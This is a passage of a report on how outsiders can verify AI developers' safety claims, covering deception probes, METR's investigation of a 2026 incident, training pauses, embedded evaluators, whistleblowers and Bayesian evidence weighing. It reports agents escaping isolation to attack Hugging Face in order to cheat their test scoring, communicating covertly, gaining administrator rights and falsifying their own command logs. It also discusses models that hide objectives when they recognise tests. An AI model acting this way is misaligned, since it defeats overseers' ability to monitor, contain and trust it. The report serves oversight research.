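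The third premise holds for a model that always recognizes a test and always hides its objective. But a model that recognizes only about half of its tests, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly did, would probably reveal a crude objective over hundreds of varied tests, so a long record of good behavior is some evidence that it has no such objective. That evidence is weaker if the objective would affect the model's behavior only in a rare situation that no test reproduces convincingly.

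Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioral tests for many other purposes. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability or measure its bias. Auditors can also verify a commitment to run a certain test. They should confirm that the developer ran it, but not endorse a conclusion that the test can't support.

Access to a model's internals could help with the fifth step. A linear probe is a simple statistical test applied to the numbers inside a model while it processes text. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive in ordinary use, fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. The researchers also had access that most outside auditors don't get.

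A probe meant to detect deception may instead detect something that merely accompanies it, and a developer could train a model to pass the probe. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the best objection to their proposal. They would also test whether disabling certain parts of the model changes its behavior, and check whether the relevant internal pattern appeared during safety training. The auditor would set the pass marks beforehand, repeat the work in a sealed computing environment, and publish the outcome even if it couldn't reproduce the developer's results. They think probes and small-scale versions of the disabling test are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full procedure isn't yet feasible for the largest models.

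Verifiers can use logs to see what a model did in real work, and interviews to learn whether staff ignored an alarm or skipped a required approval. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that many risks depend on factors such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo argues that testing finished models just before release couldn't have caught a serious incident at OpenAI in July, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo would benefit from wider access, but it's probably right about this case, since the main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

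### What METR learned from OpenAI's agents

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet when agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know the attack was happening. The company could therefore have honestly but wrongly reported that its agents were isolated.

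OpenAI invited two METR employees and a Redwood researcher to carry out the investigation reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, with the chains of thought, and a copy of the agents' main message board. OpenAI also provided about $400,000 of free computing for the analysis, but METR took no payment.

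METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been unable to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how their test's scoring software worked so they could cheat it. Agents also falsified the record of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case METR found was small and easy to spot.

METR also checked whether it had enough of the evidence. OpenAI had first given it about 285 transcripts chosen by searching for signs of an intrusion, which could have left out agents that did other things. After METR pointed this out, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action behind each one. It concluded that agents in its collection produced well over 95%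 of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. Other auditors could use this method whenever a company selects the documents they see.

METR couldn't resolve several important questions:

- It couldn't question the main model. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- It couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset.
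- It thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board's records, but couldn't rule it out. Agents had gained administrator rights over the relevant systems by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July.
- It had to leave much of the analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the incident. The AI analysts made some errors that METR didn't notice for some time.

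METR answered seven questions, nearly all with evidence from 7 to 13 July. But agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement excluded other questions, so METR didn't assess how training had produced the behavior, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

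OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR kept the right to describe the agreement's scope and general terms, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. METR admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

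In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader argued that a report produced under such terms can't be called independent, while another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back for more data. Both have a point, since METR reached its own conclusions from a large body of evidence, but OpenAI decided which questions METR could investigate.

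OpenAI's own report covers a longer period. METR hadn't seen it before publication and didn't check its claims. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate important findings, but readers depend mainly on OpenAI and advisers it chose for information about events that METR's questions didn't cover.

### How could an outsider verify a training pause?

OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses after their agents caused security incidents in 2026. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. After another incident on 20 September, it announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused work for several weeks in some higher-risk reinforcement learning environments,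 which are simulated tasks its models practice on.

To confirm any of these statements, an outsider would need answers to four questions:

- Which runs stopped? The company should identify each one and provide a fingerprint of the last saved copy of the model. A pause in training "aimed at deployment" may allow training for research to continue.
- What had the company planned to do? Pausing a run that wasn't due to start for another month changes very little.
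- Which clusters were involved, and what did their chips do instead? A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that stops one run for two weeks could perform about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP of other work in that time.
- When did each run resume, and what had changed? The verifier would need the time of the first new job, the name of the person who approved it, and evidence that the promised safeguards were working.

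Job logs and power readings could help show whether a whole cluster stopped training. They would be much less helpful with Anthropic's pause, because a company can remove some practice tasks while the same chips keep training on others. The verifier would have to compare the task lists from before and during the pause.

A fingerprint of the model's last saved copy could later help establish that a paused training run resumed from the same point. But somebody could have trained another copy elsewhere during the pause, so the verifier would still need an account of the company's other chips.

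METR's investigation of the July incident didn't cover OpenAI's planned repairs, and METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no investigation of either company's pauses. Its October work on OpenAI's monitoring system is evidence about whether that safeguard was adequate, but not about whether particular runs had stopped. Outsiders therefore rely mainly on the companies' statements to know exactly what paused and when it resumed.

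### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. It could observe a pause as it happened, or learn about an internal model before an incident. Anthropic's Amodei proposed the arrangement in September 2026 and committed his company to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's relationship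 with Anthropic does not meet that standard.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is stronger. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture details. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. OpenAI had much broader redaction rights in August.

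UA.News describes METR as the only organization so far in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluators. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anyone citing an outside evaluation of Anthropic should therefore check which tier the evaluator was in.

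METR's access goes beyond AAL-1 and resembles parts of AAL-2 and AAL-3. An AAL-3 audit would also need detailed compute accounts and authority to examine any part of the company. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Six people can't personally read everything that thousands of AI agents produce, as the investigation at OpenAI showed.

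OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November for a first phase of embedded assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI instead presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord.

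Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed that accord in late September and committed to using independent external auditors. The accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they examine and what they publish. To check whether a signatory has kept this commitment, a verifier should ask to see the auditor's contract and find out who the auditor is, who pays it and who can block its findings. A signed agreement can prove that a company appointed an auditor, but it doesn't establish that the auditor saw enough to reach a reliable conclusion.

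## What can employees and intelligence services add?

In its August investigation at OpenAI, METR could read only the records the company supplied. Someone who worked on a project can tell a verifier about records the company held back, or about a building that appears in no records.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to use what people know. Staff can report violations through whistleblower programs, they may accidentally reveal violations in interviews, and national intelligence services can discover violations without anyone's cooperation. Each method can provide evidence about all four claims, and none depends on new technology.

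Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective and point to strong precedents. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the success of these methods depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Their caution seems right, since the precedents show that people sometimes reveal violations but don't show how often everyone kept quiet.

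The people who would know depend on the violation:

- For a false declaration or a missing test (1A and 1B), they include the researchers and engineers who worked on the run and the managers who ordered the lie.
- For an undeclared job on known chips (2A), they also include the staff who run the cluster.
- For a hidden cluster (2B), they also include builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and electricity, and whoever handled the contracts and payments.

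Human sources are especially promising for finding hidden clusters, because outside observers may miss a small site. Hiding a cluster can also increase the number of people who know about it. For example, a developer that put a data center underwater to avoid detection by satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one before.

### How likely is it that somebody talks?

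Suppose k people know about a violation, and each independently reports it with probability p. The formula for sampling log entries also gives the chance of at least one report:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| People who know (k) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 85 | 8% | 57% | 99% |
| 287 | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% |

The last two rows are the numbers of "core contributors" and of all contributors that OpenAI listed for GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff. Google listed 1,254 contributors for its first Gemini models. In groups that large, a secret is hard to keep even if each person is unlikely to report it.

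But nobody has measured p, and people in one company don't decide independently, partly because of loyalty. Suppose 85 people know, and there is an 80% chance that the group is so loyal that nobody would report. Otherwise, each person has a 25% chance of reporting. The average p is still 5%, but the chance of at least one report is 20%, instead of the 99% it would be if they decided independently, and it would still be 20% if a thousand people knew.

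Fear also affects everyone at once. OpenAI fired three safety employees around the start of October 2026, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Two of them said that OpenAI had cited their contact with outside evaluators. One had been the technical contact for the investigation by METR and Redwood. OpenAI says that all three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once and that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. The three warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If fear cut p from 5% to 0.5% in a group of 85, the chance of at least one report would fall from 99% to 35%.

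Secrecy reduces k. If 287 people work on a run but only five know that the company didn't declare it, then at p = 1% the chance that someone reports it falls from 94% to 5%. The company would probably also choose those five for their loyalty, which would lower p.

The value of k may fall further as AI systems take over engineering work, though Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as executives and data center staff. They also suggest training the AI systems that do this work to report violations, so that a violator would need a person to remove this behavior. A verifier shouldn't depend on AI informants, however, because agents falsified some of their own records in the July incident.

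### Whistleblower programs

A state that breaks an agreement may watch its engineers' offices and computers, so an encrypted website might not protect someone who uses it to report the violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier run a secure office near the developer's. The agreement would require the developer to send relevant employees there regularly. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the developer couldn't tell who had reported something.

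During a visit, employees could read the parts of the declaration that concern their work, on a supervised computer whose screen neither side's representatives can see. Without seeing the declaration, even employees who are protected from retaliation may not know that something is missing from it. An electrician, for example, may know about a building without knowing that its owner left it out of the declaration.

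The developer might keep the best-informed people away or send impostors. The verifier can check the people it sends against publications and social media, and ask questions that someone in their claimed jobs should be able to answer. Each impostor is another person who could reveal the deception.

The best evidence for such programs comes from their use against corporate fraud. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Rewards are 10–30% of the fines a tip contributed to, which implies at least $2 billion in fines. Paid tips can lead to large cases, although these figures don't measure how many frauds went unreported.

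In arms control, defectors have sometimes played this role. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then admitted more about its biological weapons and gave inspectors hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. Kamel returned to Iraq in 1996, and members of his clan killed him within days. Baker and colleagues include asylum among the incentives a program might offer.

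The fear of losing money can discourage AI staff from speaking. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a researcher who risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign OpenAI's lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. At the SEC's whistleblower reward rates, it would take a fine of about $7–20 million to replace that equity. Rewards may attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for allegations that the verifier can confirm independently.

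### Legal protection in the United States and the EU

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and the laws that cover private companies generally apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI companies' employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken a law. He tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

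California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, explains that state law now protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a developer broke SB 53, for example by making a false statement about its safety framework or failing to report a serious incident.

SB 53 also protects employees who report a danger that breaks no law, but only if their job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If our rule on declaring and testing large runs were a statute, an employee in California could report an undeclared run as a violation of law without having to show such a danger.

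The law has several weaknesses:

- It doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators. New York's general whistleblower law does cover contractors.
- The state can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliation, though the employee can also sue for damages.
- It protects reports to government bodies and to certain people inside the company. A private evaluator such as METR isn't on that list, so an employee who takes a concern there may have no protection.

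The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a developer report anonymously, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. For our rule, the Office would have to act well before the three-month deadline, because a cluster of 10,000 chips could complete a prohibited run within a month.

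Until 2 August 2026, people who reported violations of the AI Act didn't automatically have legal protection from retaliation. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive was due to cover them, including contractors and suppliers, from that date, but artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may apply it late. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice also covers whistleblower protections, and METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed it.

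It's hard to judge how much staff use these protections, because the Commission's page on its tool doesn't give the number of reports and successful confidential reports may never become public. The known cases mostly involve people who had already left. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming it had fired him for raising safety concerns.

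Others have resigned and spoken publicly. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of putting competition ahead of safety. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that David Robinson made a similar complaint about OpenAI's culture. Such warnings don't show that a company broke a particular commitment. But Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, so a verifier checking whether tests took place before release would have good reason to interview him.

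### Interviews

Interviewers can ask several people the same questions separately and compare the answers. For our rule, they might ask ten engineers when a run began, which saved copy of the model it started from, and when the test took place. This can work even if no engineer decides to expose the employer, because one careless answer may contradict the declaration.

Honest people also misremember dates, so a verifier should treat a discrepancy as a reason to request the log. It should treat identical wording from all ten engineers as a possible sign of rehearsal. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to an agreed set of topics so that staff don't reveal trade secrets, but a developer that knows the topics can prepare its staff.

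Interviews are much less useful when the inspected party controls where they happen and who attends. In November 2002, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people privately. Two months later, Hans Blix, who led one of the inspection teams, told the Council that the people his team had asked would speak only with an Iraqi official present or at Iraq's own monitoring office.

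More reliable lie detectors would make interviews harder to defeat, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because of the potential for abuse.

### National intelligence

Intelligence services can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national services rather than through its own work. They advise against giving an international agency the power to spy, because that would create a new risk for states, whereas national services already spy on them.

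A country without a strong intelligence service might rely on rivals to watch each other, trusting the United States, for example, to look for Chinese violations and China to look for American ones. Rivals have good reasons to look but also reasons to exaggerate what they find, and the third country can't easily check their claims.

Intelligence can fail because a violator involves only a few people, vets them carefully and keeps them under surveillance. It may also reveal something other than what the verifier needs to know. For example, about 50,000 chips are missing from the known sites of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. This is a reason to investigate who influenced the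 company, but it doesn't show where the missing chips are.

### The IAEA's dispute over information from other states

IAEA members have argued about whether an international verifier should use information that other states supply. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), a collection of papers by Russian, American and other experts, traces the argument to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear program before 1991, when it concentrated on what states had declared. That failure led to the state-level concept, under which the agency also uses information from other states.

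In 2012, several states objected that the agency hadn't clearly described this approach, and some feared it could lead to biased, politically motivated conclusions. Their concern about outside information was reasonable, because a government that supplies intelligence chooses what to pass on, and the accused state may be unable to examine the source.

The dispute led to a 2015 resolution that called on the agency to stay strictly within its existing agreements and to consult each state about the plan for inspecting it. The agency can still use information from other states to plan its work, but it must base its conclusions on its own findings.

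The Nuclear Threat Initiative experts endorsed this division and wanted the agency to explain it better. Some also suggested a standard procedure for receiving such information. One of the papers adds that the agency should describe the information behind a conclusion to its governing board and be ready to defend it in open discussion. The agency can do this with an inspector's measurement, but usually not with a secret informant's report.

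### What should a verifier do with a tip?

An AI verifier could adopt the IAEA's division. Suppose a foreign intelligence service reports that a developer has 10,000 undeclared chips in a converted factory. The verifier can't publish the report and doesn't know who the informant is, but it can look for the power supply and cooling that so many chips would need, compare the developer's purchases with its declared sites, and ask to visit. If inspectors find the chips, the verifier can publish what they saw without mentioning the tip.

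The visit may expose the informant, especially if only five people knew about the factory. The verifier could inspect several sites in the same week or wait for a routine visit, but waiting gives the developer more time to move the chips.

A second source helps only if it's independent. Two intelligence services may have the same informant, and two employees may have heard the same rumor. The verifier should ask each source how they know, and prefer a delivery record to another person repeating the story.

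The tip may also be deliberately false. A rival could invent one to get inspectors into a competitor's data center. The inspected party could also submit one itself, to waste the inspectors' time or discredit the reporting channel.

In March 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger weren't authentic. Other states had supplied them. The agency had compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government. A verifier that receives leaked job logs could similarly compare them with logs it has already checked.

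Many false tips will be honest mistakes. If each of 10,000 employees has a one-in-10,000 chance of wrongly reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one false report that year is 63%. A verifier with more potential witnesses therefore needs more staff to follow up on their reports. If the verifier visits the factory and finds nothing, it should keep the tip on file, since the informant may have been wrong only about the address.

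## How should confidence change as evidence comes in?

When inspectors visit the address in a tip and find no chips, a hidden site becomes less likely but not impossible. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how large the change should be. It's easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, because the claim is true in one case for every nine in which it's false. The rule is:

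posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds are the verifier's odds that the claim is true before and after the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

### Is there a hidden large site?

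Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a treaty member is hiding a data center with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The verifier starts with a 10% probability that such a site exists. It pays for a satellite search that would find the site 80% of the time if it exists and raise a false alarm 5% of the time if it doesn't. The search finds nothing. That result has a probability of 20% if the site exists and 95% if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 0.21 gives odds of about 0.023 to 1, which is a probability of 2.3%.

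Auditors then discover a gap in the country's chip records. Gaps often have innocent causes, so the verifier judges this one to be only twice as likely if there is a hidden site as if there isn't. The odds of a hidden site double, and the probability rises to 4.5%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary countries:

| | Countries with a hidden site | Countries without one | Probability of a hidden site |
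|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The satellite search finds nothing | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| The chip records also show a gap | 8 | 171 | 4.5% |

The last row assumes that such a gap exists in 40% of countries with a hidden site and 20% of countries without one. Any other pair of percentages in a 2:1 ratio would give the same answer.

If the search had raised an alarm instead, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.80 / 0.05, or 16, and the probability would have risen from 10% to 64%, leaving a 36% chance that the alarm was false.

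### Searches that find nothing

A search that finds nothing is evidence only to the extent that it could have found something. The table shows what the verifier's probability would be after such a search if it started at 10% and the false alarm rate stayed at 5%.

| Chance that the search would find an existing site | Probability of a hidden site after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
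| 20% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 10% |

In the last row, the search is as likely to raise an alarm when there is no site as when there is one, so its result is no evidence either way.

An average detection rate can also be misleading. Suppose that of the 100 countries with a hidden site, 80 have put it in an ordinary building with visible cooling equipment, where the search always finds it. The other 20 have put it underground or underwater, where the search never does. The average is still 80%, but if the search finds nothing, any hidden site must be underground or underwater. Repeating the search would then teach the verifier nothing, so it should try a different method.

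Search planners formalize this reasoning. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes how they divide the area into cells and give each cell a probability of containing the wreck. They also estimate how likely a given amount of searching is to find the wreck if it is in that cell. After each failed search, they update the probabilities and use them to plan the next one. The detection estimates mattered a great deal in the Air France search. An earlier team had listened for the flight recorders' beacons over the area where the wreck lay and heard nothing, probably because the beacons had failed, and this made the area look less likely than it was.

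Astronomers face a more extreme version of this problem. According to *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011), few if any past searches could have detected an alien probe 1 to 10 meters across. Their failure to find one is therefore hardly evidence that none exists.

Some searches for data centers have similar blind spots. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases, and that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. A small site's absence from Epoch AI's database is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Electricity records can't reveal a site that generates its own power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and note that the reactors on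 some aircraft carriers can supply that much.

### Reassurances that a violator would also give

Suppose the government in our example signs a statement that it has no undeclared data centers. If 99% of compliant governments and 95% of violators would sign, the ratio is 0.96, and the probability of a hidden site falls only from 4.5% to 4.3%.

A refusal would be much more informative. About 1% of compliant governments would refuse, compared with 5% of violators, so the likelihood ratio is 5 and the probability of a violation rises to 19%. It can therefore make sense to ask for a statement even if receiving it would prove almost nothing.

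The statement is better evidence if signing a false one is risky. A verifier might ask that it list the address of every site and name an official who is liable for mistakes. If only 60% of violators would sign that version, a signature lowers the probability of a violation from 4.5% to 2.8%.

A declaration can also make verifiers more suspicious of the party that made it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of compute for weather simulations. An honest company could have done that, but a company with something to hide has more reason to declare an odd use for so many chips.

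### Sources with a common origin

Two newspaper reports of the same gap in chip records count as one piece of evidence, as do two tips from the same informant. If five newspapers ran the story and the verifier mistakenly applied the ratio of 2 for each one, the verifier's estimate of the probability of a hidden site would rise from 2.3% to 43%, when it should rise only to 4.5%.

Research on AI chips has this problem because much of it relies on one organization, Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten took their figures for traced and located chips from Epoch AI. The Federation of American Scientists presents satellite imagery as an independent check, but its work also builds on Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI finds sites partly through news reports and checks them against company disclosures. A verifier could therefore encounter the same company announcement through a newspaper, a database and a think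 tank, and mistake it for three independent sources.

Estimates of hidden computing power can also share an origin. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly track AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the project expects to be able to track down 98.5% of existing chips. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes an estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Because both figures come from the same forecasters, their agreement doesn't make either more likely to be right.

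Pieces of evidence can also be partly dependent, so the verifier should calculate the likelihood ratio for the second given the first. Suppose the verifier runs another satellite search with different images but the same method. If it would find only 10% of the sites that the earlier search missed, and its false alarm rate is again 5%, another empty result lowers the probability from 2.3% to 2.2%. Treating the searches as independent would give 0.5%.

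### An opponent who knows the test

A check's likelihood ratio depends on how violators behave, so it can change once they learn about the check. Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, reported that US authorities had followed some shipments of AI chips to see whether they ended up in China. According to BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*, which relays a Reuters report, the buyers expected this, so they inspected shipments for tracking devices and removed any they found before sending the chips on.

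Suppose a tracker would once have exposed 80% of diverted shipments, but smugglers have become better at beating it and it now exposes only 30%. Suppose also that honest shipments never look suspicious. The probability that the tracker stays at the declared address if the shipment is diverted, divided by the probability that it does so if the shipment is honest, has then risen from 0.2 to 0.7. Investigators who kept using the old ratio would put too much confidence in each shipment whose tracker stayed at the declared address.

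The same change would weaken the satellite search. If knowing how the search worked let a government lower the detection rate from 80% to 30%, an empty result would reduce the probability from 10% to 7.6%, instead of to 2.3%. The verifier can limit this effect by keeping some methods and search dates secret, and by combining checks that would each require a different disguise.

Opponents can also produce false evidence. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will greatly increase fabrication, making it more important to test a source's reliability over time and to corroborate what technical instruments collect. Forging a leaked job log would have taken an expert weeks but may soon take minutes, so the likelihood ratio for an unchecked log should move closer to 1.

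### Where can the numbers come from?

Verifiers can estimate a method's detection rate by testing it on known sites. For satellite searches, the best public trial is still the one with Clymer's classifier, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would find a deliberately hidden site. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) describes the same difficulty in the search for life on other planets, where nobody can reliably estimate how often a search would miss aliens until someone has found some. Verifiers are in a better position because they can study ordinary data centers and could build a small hidden one.

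Some kinds of site lack even a basic trial. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect underwater data centers. It begins that work by assessing heat, sound and visual surveillance.

Red-team exercises, in which experts try to defeat a check, are better suited to measuring how often it misses deliberate concealment. The power monitor that Kimpson tested caught all 188 episodes of hidden training. If those episodes were independent, the miss rate for that kind of concealment would be below 1.6% with 95% confidence. But they all came from one chip and one small model, so the result can't support such a precise figure for a whole data center.

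Past cases can inform both priors and estimates of detection rates. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the records of verification systems for nuclear nonproliferation, limits on American and Russian weapons, and nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system in each category had no known major failures, having faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations and detected them all. An earlier nonproliferation system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

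This record is encouraging but small. A system that caught only half of all violations would still catch three out of three one time in eight. Undetected violations would also be missing from the record. The failures are more useful to an AI verifier because they are a reason not to assume that a detection rate measured at declared sites holds at hidden ones.

History also leaves the prior uncertain. Secret nuclear programs are rare among countries that joined the treaty, but much more common among those with the means and motive to start one. One analyst might reasonably begin at 2% and another at 20%. The evidence from our example would move them to 0.9% and 9.5%.

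The ratio for a gap in chip records is just as hard to measure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 395,000 to 570,000. ChinaTalk is most confident about this part of the total because the suppliers are public companies, but the interval is still 175,000 wide, and that much uncertainty could easily hide the site in our example. If the verifier compared two national totals and found a difference of 100,000, the ratio would be close to 1. The ratio could be much higher for a gap in one buyer's serial numbers.

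Smuggling makes national totals even less useful for this question. If smuggled chips amounted to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, the top of Epoch AI's range, they would have provided most of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A large gap in the national totals would then be likely whether or not anyone had gathered 100,000 of the chips in one place.

Many of the inputs therefore have to come from expert judgment. Even the Air France planners often had to estimate how well their sensors worked, because nobody had tested them on the same kind of object. The AI Futures Project says many of its team members had different intuitions about secret AI projects and remain very uncertain.

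### Ranges instead of single numbers

When experts disagree, a verifier can calculate with the whole range of their answers. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (Beaumont and Huth, 2017) develops a method for this and tries it on a nuclear arms inspection, where there was little or no data on how well the inspection worked.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which arrows show which events affect the probability of others. An analyst normally has to enter an exact probability for each event. Beaumont and Huth let the analyst enter unknowns instead, along with any constraints the experts agree on. In their simplest example, the probability of rain is an unknown x, and the probability that a neighbor's sprinkler is on is half of x. Software finds the lowest and highest answers consistent with the constraints. A conclusion that holds for every permitted combination of values doesn't depend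 on which expert's estimate is right.

In our example, the experts might agree only on these ranges:

| Input | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability of a hidden site | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that the satellite search would find it | 60% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio for the gap in chip records | 1 | 4 |

With the false alarm rate still at 5%, the final probability could be from 0.6% to 30%. The verifier can say that a hidden site is less likely than not, whichever expert is right, but not that the probability is below 10%.

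The range also shows which research would help. If a trial established that the search finds at least 80% of such sites, the highest answer would fall from 30% to 17%. Evidence that the ratio for the gap is at most 2 would also lower it to 17%, and both findings together would lower it to 9.5%. The verifier can weigh these reductions against the cost of each study when deciding which to fund next.

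### A ledger of claims

A verifier has to follow many claims at once, and its staff may forget why they believed something six months ago. A ledger can record how confident they are in each claim and why. The one below is for an imaginary developer on 1 December 2026. Each ratio is the factor by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the claim is false.

| Claim | Confidence | Strongest evidence for | Strongest evidence against | Next most useful check | Lapses on |
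|---|---|---|---|---|---|
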